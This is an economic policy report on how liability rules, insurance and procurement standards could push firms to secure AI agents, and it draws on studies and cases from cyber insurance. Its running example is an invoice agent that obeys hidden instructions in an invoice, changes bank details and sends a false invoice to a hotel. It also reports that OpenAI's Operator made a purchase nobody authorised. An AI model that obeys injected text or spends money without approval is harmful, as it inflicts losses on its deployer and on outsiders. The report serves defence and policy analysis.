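| An agent escaped from a laboratory test | The developer |

Suppose a vendor could spend $20,000 to make its agent ask for approval by default before changing bank details, while each of its 1,000 customers would have to spend $500 to set up the same check. Holding only the customers liable could lead them to spend $500,000 on work the vendor could have done for $20,000. Customers would gladly pay the vendor to add the check if they could tell which products had it, but for many security features they can't. A customer who switches off the vendor's check should bear the resulting loss.

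Vendors cannot fix everything, because customers often fail to install updates. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024), in *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements*, tracked the web-server software of more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018. They found that 57% used versions with severe flaws when a secure version was available. Factors affecting the cost of updating, such as whether the server ran in the cloud, explained more of the variation than how much the organisation stood to lose.

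Making a software provider liable for all damage can distort its security spending when users also need to take precautions. In the model in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2016), a fully liable provider spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on limiting the damage. A minimum security standard combined with partial liability can correct both errors.

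### August and Tunca's comparison of liability policies

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies in a model of a software vendor and its customers. Depending on the policy, the vendor would have to compensate customers for losses from attacks, pay their costs of installing patches, or meet a government security standard. Attacks spread between customers, so those who don't patch put others at risk.

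The results depend heavily on zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch. The table gives results for the long run, when the vendor has time to make its software more secure.

| Policy | If zero-day attacks are rare | If zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays customers' losses | Can improve security and overall welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap |
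| Government sets a standard | Can be better than either form of liability | Worse than sharing patching costs, unless these are high |

In the short run, when the software's level of security cannot change, making the vendor pay for losses does not help in either case. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August's summary of the research, advises against this policy altogether for software whose users put one another at risk. Even a vendor that improves its product tends to raise the price so that fewer people use it and fewer can claim for losses. Some customers who would have benefited then go without.

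This objection is weaker when the victims are outsiders. In August and Tunca's model, the vendor compensates its own customers, who chose the product and benefit from it. The hotel that paid a false invoice sent from the furniture maker's account got no benefit from the agent. A higher price could be an improvement if it discouraged a few firms from using agents that harm outsiders like this hotel.

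Prompt injection resembles a zero-day attack because a successful new attack usually arrives before any defence against it. Under August and Tunca's model, the better policy would then be to share customers' costs of protection, if these are modest. A vendor that hosts its agent can install patches itself, so its customers' costs would mostly come from setting permissions and checking logs. August suggests a discount for customers who agree to patch properly, and an agent vendor could offer one to customers who keep the restrictive default settings. But August and Tunca modelled ordinary software, so applying their results to agents is an analogy.

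### Objections to stricter liability

Victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss, and stricter liability does not help with that. Requiring deployers to keep logs and explain disputed actions would help victims who already suspect a particular firm, but it would do little for those who don't know which agent was involved.

Small firms may be unable to pay the damages they owe. In the furniture maker's situation, a company with only $5 million to lose would spend about $347,000 on security, even if the law made it liable for more than $5 million. The law could require such firms to carry insurance, or let victims claim from a larger vendor that could have prevented the loss.

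Liability could also drive away unpaid open-source developers. The web-server software that Murciano-Goroff and colleagues studied came from volunteers and a non-profit foundation, so there was no ordinary vendor to charge for patching. A law can exempt unpaid contributors and make the company that sells or deploys their code liable instead, much as the EU's new product liability rules do. But with a free agent such as OpenClaw, there may be no vendor, and the deployer may be a small business that cannot inspect the code.

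Stricter liability may delay useful agents or make them more expensive. This is a real loss where an agent does little harm to outsiders, and a blanket rule would cover a scheduling assistant as well as an agent that moves money. Applying strict liability only to agents with authority to do serious damage would avoid much of this loss. Firms could then stay outside the rule by giving their agents less authority, which is often the cheapest way to secure them.

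Firms may hide incidents, which is perhaps the hardest objection to answer. Suppose a leak has cost customers $200,000. If telling them raises the chance that the firm has to pay from 10% to 60%, telling them costs the firm $100,000 on average. If concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for it would have to be at least $1 million to offset that incentive. Reducing the damages owed by firms that report promptly would also help, but at the victims' expense unless someone else made up the difference. Firms might also stop looking for incidents, which is another reason to make them keep logs.

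### Liability designs for agents

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts liability proposals for AI agents into three groups. The stick is ordinary liability. The carrot is immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. The net is a scheme that compensates victims regardless of fault.

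A no-fault scheme could help in cases like one Haykel describes. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had built in safeguards against unapproved purchases. Those safeguards might make it hard for a victim to prove negligence, and a victim would be unlikely to sue over $31 anyway.

DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) points out that improving security and compensating victims often call for different rules. The table applies several designs to the furniture maker to show how much a rule's effect on security can differ from its effect on compensation. The safe harbours are assumed to leave a firm strictly liable if it misses the required standard.

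| Rule | Firm's security spending | Expected loss left with the victims |
|---|---|---|
| No liability to others | $532,000 | $1.26m |
| Strict liability, with a quarter of losses reaching the firm | $675,000 | $0.77m |
| Strict liability, with all losses reaching the firm | $995,000 | None |
| Safe harbour for firms that spend $995,000 | $995,000 | $0.73m |
| Safe harbour for firms that spend $600,000 | $600,000 | $1.14m |
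| No-fault fund paid for by a flat levy | $532,000 | None |

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it meets a standard written in advance. It is similar to a negligence rule, except that the firm does not have to guess what a court will consider reasonable. If the standard is too low, a safe harbour can be worse than badly enforced strict liability, because a firm that has invested the required $600,000 has no reason to invest $675,000. A real standard would list controls instead of a sum of money, and attackers would soon look for whatever the list left out.

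*Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024) discusses a proposal by Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, that would judge liability by the product itself and eligibility for a safe harbour by how the product was developed. For agents, this could mean that a vendor is always liable for a known bad feature, such as storing customers' keys unencrypted, even if its development process was well documented. A vendor that had followed good development and testing practices would be protected from claims over subtler flaws.

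The chip-card shift suggests two further conditions for a safe harbour. First, a firm should have to show that a control works, not only that it has one. For example, a deployer would have to show that its agent cannot edit bank details without approval. Second, inspectors need enough capacity to check firms' controls before the deadline. Hayashi and colleagues describe shops, mostly small and medium-sized, that had installed chip terminals but were still liable because they were waiting for certification. Visa later spared merchants some of the losses, including counterfeit payments under $25.

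Lawmakers must also decide who can bring a claim. Musser (2025) would limit software liability to people with a contract or something close to one, and judge developers by standards like those for professional malpractice. The limit would prevent an unlimited number of claims after a large failure. It would also exclude strangers such as the hotel, whose losses the furniture maker has the least reason to consider.

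Catalini and colleagues want liability to cover tail risks, the rare but very large losses that a small firm is least able to pay and that a safe harbour might leave entirely with the victims. A no-fault fund could pay for these losses, but financing it with a flat levy would give no firm a reason to be careful. Charging more for agents with wide authority or a history of claims would restore part of the incentive. Compulsory insurance would also ensure that victims get paid, at least up to the policy's limit, but it would improve security only if insurers charged less for safer agents or refused to cover dangerous ones.

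## Can insurance make firms secure their agents?

Insurers have sold cover against cyberattacks since the late 1990s. For about twenty years, most didn't charge firms much less for good security or turn many careless ones away. Both practices became more common after 2019, when ransomware made careless firms expensive to insure. This history suggests that insurance can spread a few basic controls once insurers start losing money, but insurance gives a firm little reason to protect people who have no claim against the firm.

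### How insurance could raise security

An insurer that covers a firm's losses has a reason to prevent them. Before selling a policy, it can ask about the firm's controls or inspect them. It can charge less to firms with good controls and refuse to cover firms that lack the essential ones. It can also learn which controls work from thousands of customers' claims, whereas a single firm has too few breaches to find out.

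An insurer could learn a lot about the furniture maker's invoice agent by asking whether it reads material from strangers, whether it can see private data, and whether it can send messages out or change important records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "rule of two", under which no agent should be able to do more than two of these things. The invoice agent does all three, so an insurer could charge extra or insist that a person approve every change of bank details. Employees of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents, led the paper, so its optimism about such insurance warrants some skepticism.

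Insurers have improved safety in other fields. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists responded with a project that pooled insurers' claims to study what had gone wrong. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues write that many people credit the project with much of the fall. But equipment and training improved over the same years, so the figures do not isolate the effect of insurance. The anaesthetists' problem was also easier in one respect, because no attacker was looking for ways around their precautions.

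### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Suppose that half of all firms are careful and have a 0.5% chance each year of losing $1 million, while the other half are careless and have a 1.5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge each firm about $10,000 plus expenses. That is twice a careful firm's expected loss of $5,000, so some careful firms will go without insurance. If they all do, only careless firms remain and the price has to rise to $15,000 plus expenses. Insurance for agents is prone to this problem, called adverse selection, because a standard application form reveals so little. Two customer-service agents can look identical on the form even though only one has filters on its answers and a person to handle difficult cases.

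Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. The furniture maker, which would lose $10 million in a breach, spends $532,000 on security without insurance. The table shows what it would spend if an insurer paid 80% of that loss.

| Insurance | Best security spending for the firm | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | $532,000 | 6.3% |
| Insurer pays 80%, and the premium ignores security | $183,000 | 14.1% |
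| Insurer pays 80%, and the premium falls by as much as expected claims do | $532,000 | 6.3% |

In the second row, the firm pays for all of its security but gets only a fifth of the benefit. The insurer can correct this only by measuring the firm's security accurately and adjusting the premium to match. Even then, the firm spends only what it would have spent without insurance. The insurer improves on that outcome if it knows the risk better than the firm does. If the furniture maker had spent only $300,000 because nobody there had heard of hidden text in invoices, a well-informed insurer could have pointed out the mistake and charged the firm more until it fixed it.

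### Correlated loss

An insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total in a typical year will differ from that average by about $3.1 million (one standard deviation), and in 99 years out of 100 the insurer will pay $18 million or less.

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers run agents on the same model, and that a single flaw would hit them all in the same year. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which gives a standard deviation of about $99 million.

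The difference matters because an insurer must have the money before a bad year comes. If it collects $10 million in premiums, it needs about $8 million of other capital to cover nearly any year of independent losses, but $990 million to cover losses from the shared flaw. If investors want an extra 5% a year on that capital, this adds $400 to the cost of each policy in the first case and $49,500 in the second. Few firms would pay almost $60,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000.

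Agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since a firm's own settings affect what an attack can do. But Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. Even if the 1,000 firms were split evenly among four models that failed independently, the standard deviation would be about $50 million, roughly 16 times the figure for independent losses.

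Insurers usually decline to cover correlated losses. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covered the combined losses when one model's failure hits many insurers' customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, but admit that this exclusion is hard to apply without good logs. When the invoice agent obeyed the false invoice, the insurer could blame the model, and the furniture maker could answer that the real cause was the permission to edit bank details.

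### What cyber insurers asked and charged

Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, studied 235 sets of documents that insurers filed with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The filings included 69 pricing schedules. In 39 of them, the premium depended partly on the applicant's answers to security questions. The other 30 did not use such answers, and 15 of those set one flat rate.

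Insurers also had to explain their prices to regulators. Several said they had looked at what competitors charged. One had received no claims in three years, so it had no recent claims to calculate from. Another borrowed its loss trends from insurance for people who manage other people's money, because the policies had similar limits. Most questionnaires covered measures such as antivirus software and firewalls, but only one included a question about how much the applicant spent on security. Pricing may have been less crude than the filings suggest, since many insurers let underwriters (the staff who decide whether to insure a firm and at what price) adjust a premium by judgement.

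For *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, and reviewed earlier studies. They concluded that cyber insurance was a weak way to govern security. The underwriters gave discounts for a generally good impression but could not say what any one control was worth. "It is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs," one said. Woods and Moore compare these discounts to cheap cinema tickets for students, which reward people for being students but hardly persuade anyone to enrol.

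By a rough calculation, a discount on insurance premiums may not cover the cost of securing even one agent. Romanosky and colleagues put typical premiums at $10,000 to $25,000 a year. A 10% discount on a $20,000 premium would save a firm $2,000, enough for two days of an engineer's time at $1,000 a day. Setting up proper authentication for a single agent can easily take longer.

Insurers rarely made security a condition of payment either. In one unusual case, Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health, a hospital group that had used factory-default settings and unpatched systems after claiming better security on its application. Woods and Moore report a widespread view that the customer should have negotiated those conditions out of the contract. Brokers, who arrange most policies, had little incentive to keep such conditions because they usually earn a percentage of the premium, and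 so gain more from broad, expensive cover than from cheaper cover with strict conditions. They also steered applicants towards the insurers with the fewest questions.

Insurers were more useful after a breach than before one. All nine underwriters thought the lawyers, investigators and other specialists that insurers provided reduced losses. Insurers can see the savings from a quick response in the bill, but they have no record of the attacks that better security prevented.

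### The effect of ransomware

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment to release it. Woods and Moore suggested in 2019 that a growing number of insurance claims for these attacks might force insurers to demand better security, but warned that similar hopes had been disappointed before.

Insurers became stricter once ransomware made it too expensive to combine low standards with low prices. Woods's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* describes how insurers that did so had won the customers, which stopped better-informed rivals from using what they knew. According to *Cyber Insurance*, a summary by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, more than half of brokers' clients saw prices rise by 10 to 30% in late 2020, and insurers cut the maximum they would pay in sectors such as healthcare and education. Demand was also growing, with the share of one global broker's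 clients that had cyber cover rising from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) puts American premiums at $4.6 billion in 2021, excluding one lightly regulated part of the market, more than double the 2019 figure.

Once customers were competing for cover, insurers could insist on security controls. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that insurers came to agree on requiring multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity) and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. They also began to scan customers' systems from outside instead of relying on a yearly form.

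It is harder to show that these requirements reduced losses. Woods and Moore noted in 2019 that security vendors had not shown that their products reduced losses, whereas such evidence existed for fire doors, for example. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers might have blunted the rise in ransomware if they had insisted on multi-factor authentication much earlier, but they are giving a judgement rather than a measured effect. Comparing the claims of firms with and without a control would not isolate the control's effect, because the firms that adopt it may differ in other ways. A firm that uses multi-factor authentication everywhere probably also updates its software promptly and trains its staff, and any of these could explain a better record.

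Insurers could run a much better test with their own records. Policies come up for renewal throughout the year, on dates that have little to do with a firm's security. An insurer that introduced a new requirement for agents in January could compare breaches among customers who had to meet it at once with breaches among those whose policies ran until December. Several insurers would probably have to pool their claims to get enough breaches for a reliable answer, and they have been slow to do so. Trout and colleagues note that major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021.

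The stricter requirements also have limited reach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most policies still encourage firms to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one, and that many small organisations have no cover. Even when a business is insured, insurance pays for only 28% of its losses in the average breach, according to an estimate cited by Trout and colleagues. At that rate, a control that prevents $100,000 of expected losses saves the insurer $28,000, so the insurer would lose money by offering a larger discount.

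### Which policies cover an agent now?

Many firms do not know whether their insurance covers the AI agents they use. Older policies often neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026. Insurers have not priced this risk, and their customers cannot be sure that a claim would be paid.

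The furniture maker might claim its $108,000 loss under a cyber policy. But such a policy may pay only if someone gained unauthorised access to a computer system, and Leung and colleagues consider it unclear whether hidden instructions in an invoice count. The attacker never logged in, and the agent used permissions the firm had given it. A claim is weaker still if an agent deletes records by mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that there may then be no intruder, and so nothing to trigger the policy. Policies that do mention AI may pay much less for AI claims. In the magazine's example, a firm with $5 million of cover could collect $500,000 for such a claim.

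Insurers will also find these claims hard to investigate. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li observes that agents leave sparse records and may not behave the same way twice. If a deployer blames the vendor and the vendor blames the deployer's settings, their insurers may have to resolve the dispute before anyone gets paid.

### Exclusions for AI

Many insurers are responding to the uncertainty by withdrawing cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard American policy forms, introduced endorsements that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The wording applies to any machine-learning model that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", which includes both agents and simple chatbots.

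The exclusion is optional, and it makes little difference to the furniture maker. General liability policies mostly cover injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so one would probably not have covered the stolen payment anyway. The exclusion would matter more to a company whose agent controls machinery.

W. R. Berkley went further and filed a form, PC 51380, that excludes AI altogether from policies covering directors, professional errors and the duties of people who manage others' money. Leung and colleagues judged that it excluded 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied. Trout and colleagues list Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance among the companies with their own exclusions, and report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. These exclusions apply to particular kinds of policy, and a filed form does not necessarily appear in every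 contract. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), an April presentation to insurers at Lloyd's, set out both an absolute exclusion for AI and questions insurers could ask applicants instead.

An exclusion can improve security a little, because a firm that bears the whole loss has more reason to prevent it. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the agent or collect data on what goes wrong.

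### New policies for agents

A few specialists now sell insurance that expressly covers AI. The table is based on Leung and colleagues, who relied mainly on the sellers' public statements.

| Policy | Started | What it is for | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | Models that perform worse than their seller guaranteed | None given |
| Armilla AI Liability | April 2025 | Legal claims over AI errors, such as invented facts | $25 million |
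| AIUC AI Liability | July 2025 | Failures of AI agents | $50 million |
| Coalition's AI endorsement | 2025 | AI incidents within an ordinary cyber policy | None given |
| Testudo AI Liability | January 2026 | AI claims against mid-sized firms | None given |
| HSB AI Liability | March 2026 | AI claims against small businesses | None given |

Leung and colleagues found that AIUC's marketing material appeared to cover 44 of their 55 threats, Coalition's 41 and Armilla's 30. But they counted a threat as covered if the material named it or described it broadly enough, and they warn that a study of the actual contracts would find substantially less cover.

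Most prices are not public. Trout and colleagues describe the policies as expensive, often narrow and in short supply, but give no premiums. American insurers must file their prices with state regulators only if they sell in the regulated "admitted" market, and specialists backed by Lloyd's generally sell outside it. So nobody can repeat Romanosky and colleagues' study for most of these policies, or check whether a firm with a well-secured agent pays less.

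Several of the sellers, including AIUC, Armilla and Testudo, are managing general agents, which design policies and choose customers while other insurers put up most of the money for claims. Managing general agents usually earn commission on what they sell, so they may be tempted to accept too many risky customers, much as brokers were in cyber insurance. The insurers backing them can limit this by sharing profits with them or by withdrawing their backing after bad results.

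The new policies also do not seem to reward the most useful precaution, which is to keep any agent from being able to read strangers' messages, see private data and communicate with the outside world all at once. Leung and colleagues found no public sign that insurers price this combination directly. They argue that underwriters should ask about it first, and that firms should not buy insurance instead of fixing it.

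### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC tries to link insurance to inspection through its AIUC-1 standard, published in July 2025. To get a certificate, a company must have specified controls and its agent must pass tests by an outside assessor. Controls against invented facts include citations that users can see and filters that check the agent's answers against its sources. The assessor repeats the tests every quarter, and AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. Trout and colleagues contrast this with ISO 42001, a general standard for managing AI, which does not mention invented facts and will probably change only about every five years.

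Quarterly testing suits agents better than the yearly questionnaires of early cyber insurance, because a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight. Insurers could also use the test results to help set prices before they have many claims to learn from, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) would calculate premiums from records of what agents do and what their customers stand to lose.

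Rune Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". Those incentives may give AIUC-1 an advantage over privacy seals and other certificates whose issuers lose nothing when a certified product fails. But AIUC also wants its standard to be popular, and its insurance partners bear most of the cost if the standard is too easy to meet. According to AgentInsured, a website about agent insurance, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs bought the first policy based on AIUC-1 in February 2026. There has been little time since then to learn from claims whether certified agents cause smaller losses.

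AIUC-1 does not include controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so many certified firms could still suffer the same model failure at the same time.

### Why insurance does not protect strangers

Insurance pays for losses that the policyholder would otherwise bear, including direct losses, such as stolen money, and debts to others, such as damages. If a court rejects the claim of the hotel that lost $30,000 to a false invoice from the furniture maker's email account, the furniture maker owes the hotel nothing, and neither does its insurer. The insurer then has no financial reason to ask for a check on the agent's outgoing messages, even an inexpensive one.

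The same limit applies to the whole security budget. If a perfectly informed insurer set the premiums, the furniture maker would spend $532,000 when liable for none of the $20 million that a breach costs other people, and $995,000, the best amount for everyone, when liable for all of it. The difference comes from liability law, which the insurer reflects in its premiums. Insurance does add to the incentive to spend on security when a firm is too poor to pay what it owes, which is the main argument for compulsory cover.

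A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm. Trout describes cyber insurers that hired lawyers to stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with policyholders, because a written account of a policyholder's mistakes could help victims sue. This lowered the insurers' costs but left policyholders less able to prevent another breach. Trout thinks only changes in the law, such as disclosure rules and clearer liability, can fix the problem.

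Some outsiders do benefit if they have the same insurer. Trout gives the example of fire insurance, where a company that insures most of a street gains when one owner makes a house fire-resistant, because the neighbours' houses are safer too. The two business partners who could infect each other are in a similar position. With neither protected, each had an expected loss of $280,000, and protecting each one cost $190,000. An insurer that covered only one of them would save $180,000 in claims by paying for its protection, $10,000 less than the protection cost. An insurer that covered both could spend $380,000 to protect them and save $560,000 in claims.

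In practice this effect seems weak. None of the nine underwriters whom Woods and Moore interviewed mentioned it, and an insurer with a small market share will rarely cover both the breached firm and the firms it infects.

Premiums can also discourage firms from using agents too widely, even if insurers judge security badly. Trout argues that a premium that rises with the scale of a firm's activity makes the firm pay in advance for taking more risk. If the furniture maker paid a premium for each invoice its agent handled, it would have a reason not to use the agent for work a person could do almost as cheaply. In Choi's model, where much of the harm comes from deploying agents too widely, such a premium could help more than a discount for better logs. But it would still reflect only the losses the insurer expects to pay.

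## Can procurement standards make agents more secure?

Insurers ask for security that reduces the claims they expect to pay, but a large customer can ask for more. A government department can refuse to buy an agent unless the vendor adds a check on outgoing messages, even if third parties deceived by those messages could never sue. Earlier procurement schemes suggest that such demands work best when the buyer can test a control itself and worst when it accepts a signed promise, though nobody has yet shown that they work for agents.

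### Why a buyer's size matters

Small buyers can't judge an agent's security, partly because testing it is expensive. Suppose a proper test costs $100,000 and a secure agent saves each office that uses it $1,000 a year. A small furniture maker wouldn't pay for the test. A government that wants the agent in 1,000 offices would spend only $100 per office on the test.

The government can set a minimum security standard, require proof that products meet it, and refuse any that don't. A vendor may still profit from poor security if it only has to lower its price a little, but probably not if it would lose 1,000 sales. But the threat of refusal is believable only if the buyer has an alternative. An agency whose staff all use one company's email and document software will find it hard to turn down that company's agent. If no vendor meets the standard, the agency must waive its rule or go without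 an agent.

### Does better security reach other customers?

Suppose the same vendor has 9,000 other customers, and that keeping a separate version for the government would cost $1 million a year. If the extra security costs $50 per customer, the vendor can give it to everyone else for $450,000, so it sells one secure product. If it costs $300 per customer, upgrading the others would cost $2.7 million, and the vendor will keep two versions unless the others pay more for the secure one.

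Cloud vendors often sell separate versions to government agencies and their contractors. Amazon opened a cloud region for American government work in 2011, and Microsoft sells a version of its office software for defence contractors. Vendors can also build a security control once and charge extra for it. In 2023 hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for several American agencies. The State Department noticed because it paid for a more expensive licence with more detailed logs. Microsoft agreed to give many of those logs to its other customers for free, but only after the breach and criticism from officials of an important customer, the American government.

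For agents, spillover is most likely where all customers share the same code or servers. A vendor that encrypts its stored access tokens for one customer will probably do it for all. But if a government makes the vendor remove the agent's permission to edit bank details, the furniture maker's copy may keep that permission, because the vendor can easily change a setting for just one customer.

### Who checked, and who paid the checker

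| Scheme | Who checks | Who pays for the check | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book (US, 1980s) | The government | Mostly the government | The checker relied on the result, but evaluations were slow |
| Common Criteria | A licensed laboratory | The vendor | Vendors could look for an easy evaluator |
| US defence self-assessment | The contractor | The contractor | Some scores were badly wrong |
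| CMMC, middle level | Usually an accredited assessor | The contractor | Too early to say |
| US software attestation | Nobody, in most cases | Nobody | No measured effect |
| PCI DSS | An assessor, or the merchant if it is small | The merchant | Breached firms rarely met the standard |
| Cyber Essentials (UK) | A certification body | The applicant | Far fewer insurance claims, with strong selection |

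The Orange Book was the American government's standard for secure computer systems, and government staff evaluated products against it. Anderson thought its great virtue was that the evaluator was also the customer. The European scheme that followed made the vendor pay for evaluation, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Governments licensed the laboratories and could in theory withdraw the licence of a careless one. But Anderson had worked on half a dozen or so disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory, and he suspected that the lack of real penalties was partly why. Disputed evaluations are the most likely to have gone wrong, so his experience is weak evidence about the typical one.

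Anderson also noticed that a certificate can hurt the people it is meant to protect. If someone forges a customer's digital signature, the customer may need a court to order the release of the signature product's technical documents. A judge may be less willing to do so if the product has a certificate. An agent vendor could likewise use a certificate to argue that a loss must have been the customer's fault.

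Government security evaluations did not always test products as customers used them. In 1995 Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned an Orange Book rating, but only for a computer with no network connection, and most offices used it on a network.

### From self-assessment to CMMC

From the end of 2017, American defence contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At first, they mostly assessed their own compliance. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142, on a scale that runs down to −203. MORSECORP corrected the score it had reported 11 months later, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

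One company's score shows how far a self-assessment can be from an outsider's, and that the threat of prosecution does not always lead to a quick correction. A single case can't show how often contractors exaggerated.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors with less sensitive information still assess themselves, but most of those subject to the 110 requirements need an assessment by an accredited assessor every three years. Government staff check the most sensitive programmes. The Pentagon scheduled the accredited assessments to start appearing in contracts on 10 November 2026 and to cover all relevant contracts by November 2028.

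CMMC only partly avoids the weakness of Common Criteria, because contractors still choose and pay their assessors. Assessors are not allowed to inspect a company they have advised on the same requirements, which removes one conflict of interest, but they still have an incentive to be lenient to attract business. It would help if government inspectors repeated a random sample of the assessments and published how often their results differed from the originals.

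### The rise and fall of software attestations

An attestation is a supplier's own signed statement that it meets a security standard. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the American government's attestation form to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to software that many agencies used. From 2024, companies selling software to the government generally had to attest that they developed it securely. A January 2025 plan would have had CISA check these attestations, but the next administration dropped it that June.

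The form became optional on 23 January 2026, when White House budget director Vought (2026) cancelled the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling the process "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides what proof to ask for. It can still use the old form, or contractually require the vendor to supply a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

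Vought was right that the form was unproven. No study seems to have compared vendors' security before and after they signed, and the form was compulsory for less than two years. But the new approach is just as unproven, and it gives up some of the government's leverage as a single large buyer. Vendors can ignore the strictest agency's standard without losing their sales to the others, whereas failing a government-wide standard would put every federal sale at risk. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, expects the change to increase uncertainty for software sellers. SC Media points agencies to CISA's software buying guide, which they could adopt together.

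### PCI DSS

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is a private purchasing rule. The largest card networks published it in 2004, and a merchant that wants to take cards must accept it in the contract with its bank. The largest merchants need a yearly visit from an assessor, while small ones usually fill in a questionnaire.

Verizon, a communications company that sells such assessments, found that only 27.9% of the organisations it assessed in 2019 had stayed fully compliant between yearly checks. It has also said that none of the firms whose card breaches it investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. If compliance made no difference, more than a quarter of those firms should have been compliant, so the standard looks very effective.

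However, Verizon examined the two groups differently. An investigator who arrives after a theft knows where the thieves got in and can look for the broken rule, whereas an assessor on a routine visit has to sample. An assessor certified the American retailer Target in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking 40 million card numbers from it. A fair comparison would use each firm's last assessment before anyone knew of a breach.

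### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 and soon required it for contracts involving personal data or certain technical services. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. In the cheaper version, which costs a small firm a few hundred pounds a year, a certification body reviews the firm's answers to a questionnaire. In the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the firm's systems.

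The British government says that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful firms are more likely to get a certificate, so some of the difference would exist without the scheme. But this selection effect would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. Suppose uncertified firms make 100 claims and an equal number of certified firms make 8. If the certified firms would have made only 50 claims without the controls because they were more careful, the controls would still have prevented 42 of those 50, or 84%. A bigger worry may be that the percentage is based on few claims, which could make it very imprecise.

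The wealth manager St. James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus certification from all of its more than 2,800 partner firms and reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Selection bias is less of a concern here because careless firms had to take part too. But the comparison has no control group, and the company may have made other improvements at the same time.

Cyber Essentials probably works as well as it does because its five controls stop common attacks that criminals try on everyone. Researchers at Lancaster University judged that the controls would fully or partly mitigate nearly all of 200 known vulnerabilities, assuming attackers used widely available tools. Nobody has yet found controls that work as well against instructions hidden in an invoice, although limiting an agent's authority probably comes closest.

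### What NIST has published for agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began work on standards for agents in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The centre has since changed its name, because American agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's recent documents also use it for ordinary agents.

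By early December 2026 the initiative had produced useful material, but little that a buyer could copy into a contract. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. The classification helps a buyer name the attacks it wants a vendor to test, but it doesn't set a pass mark. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

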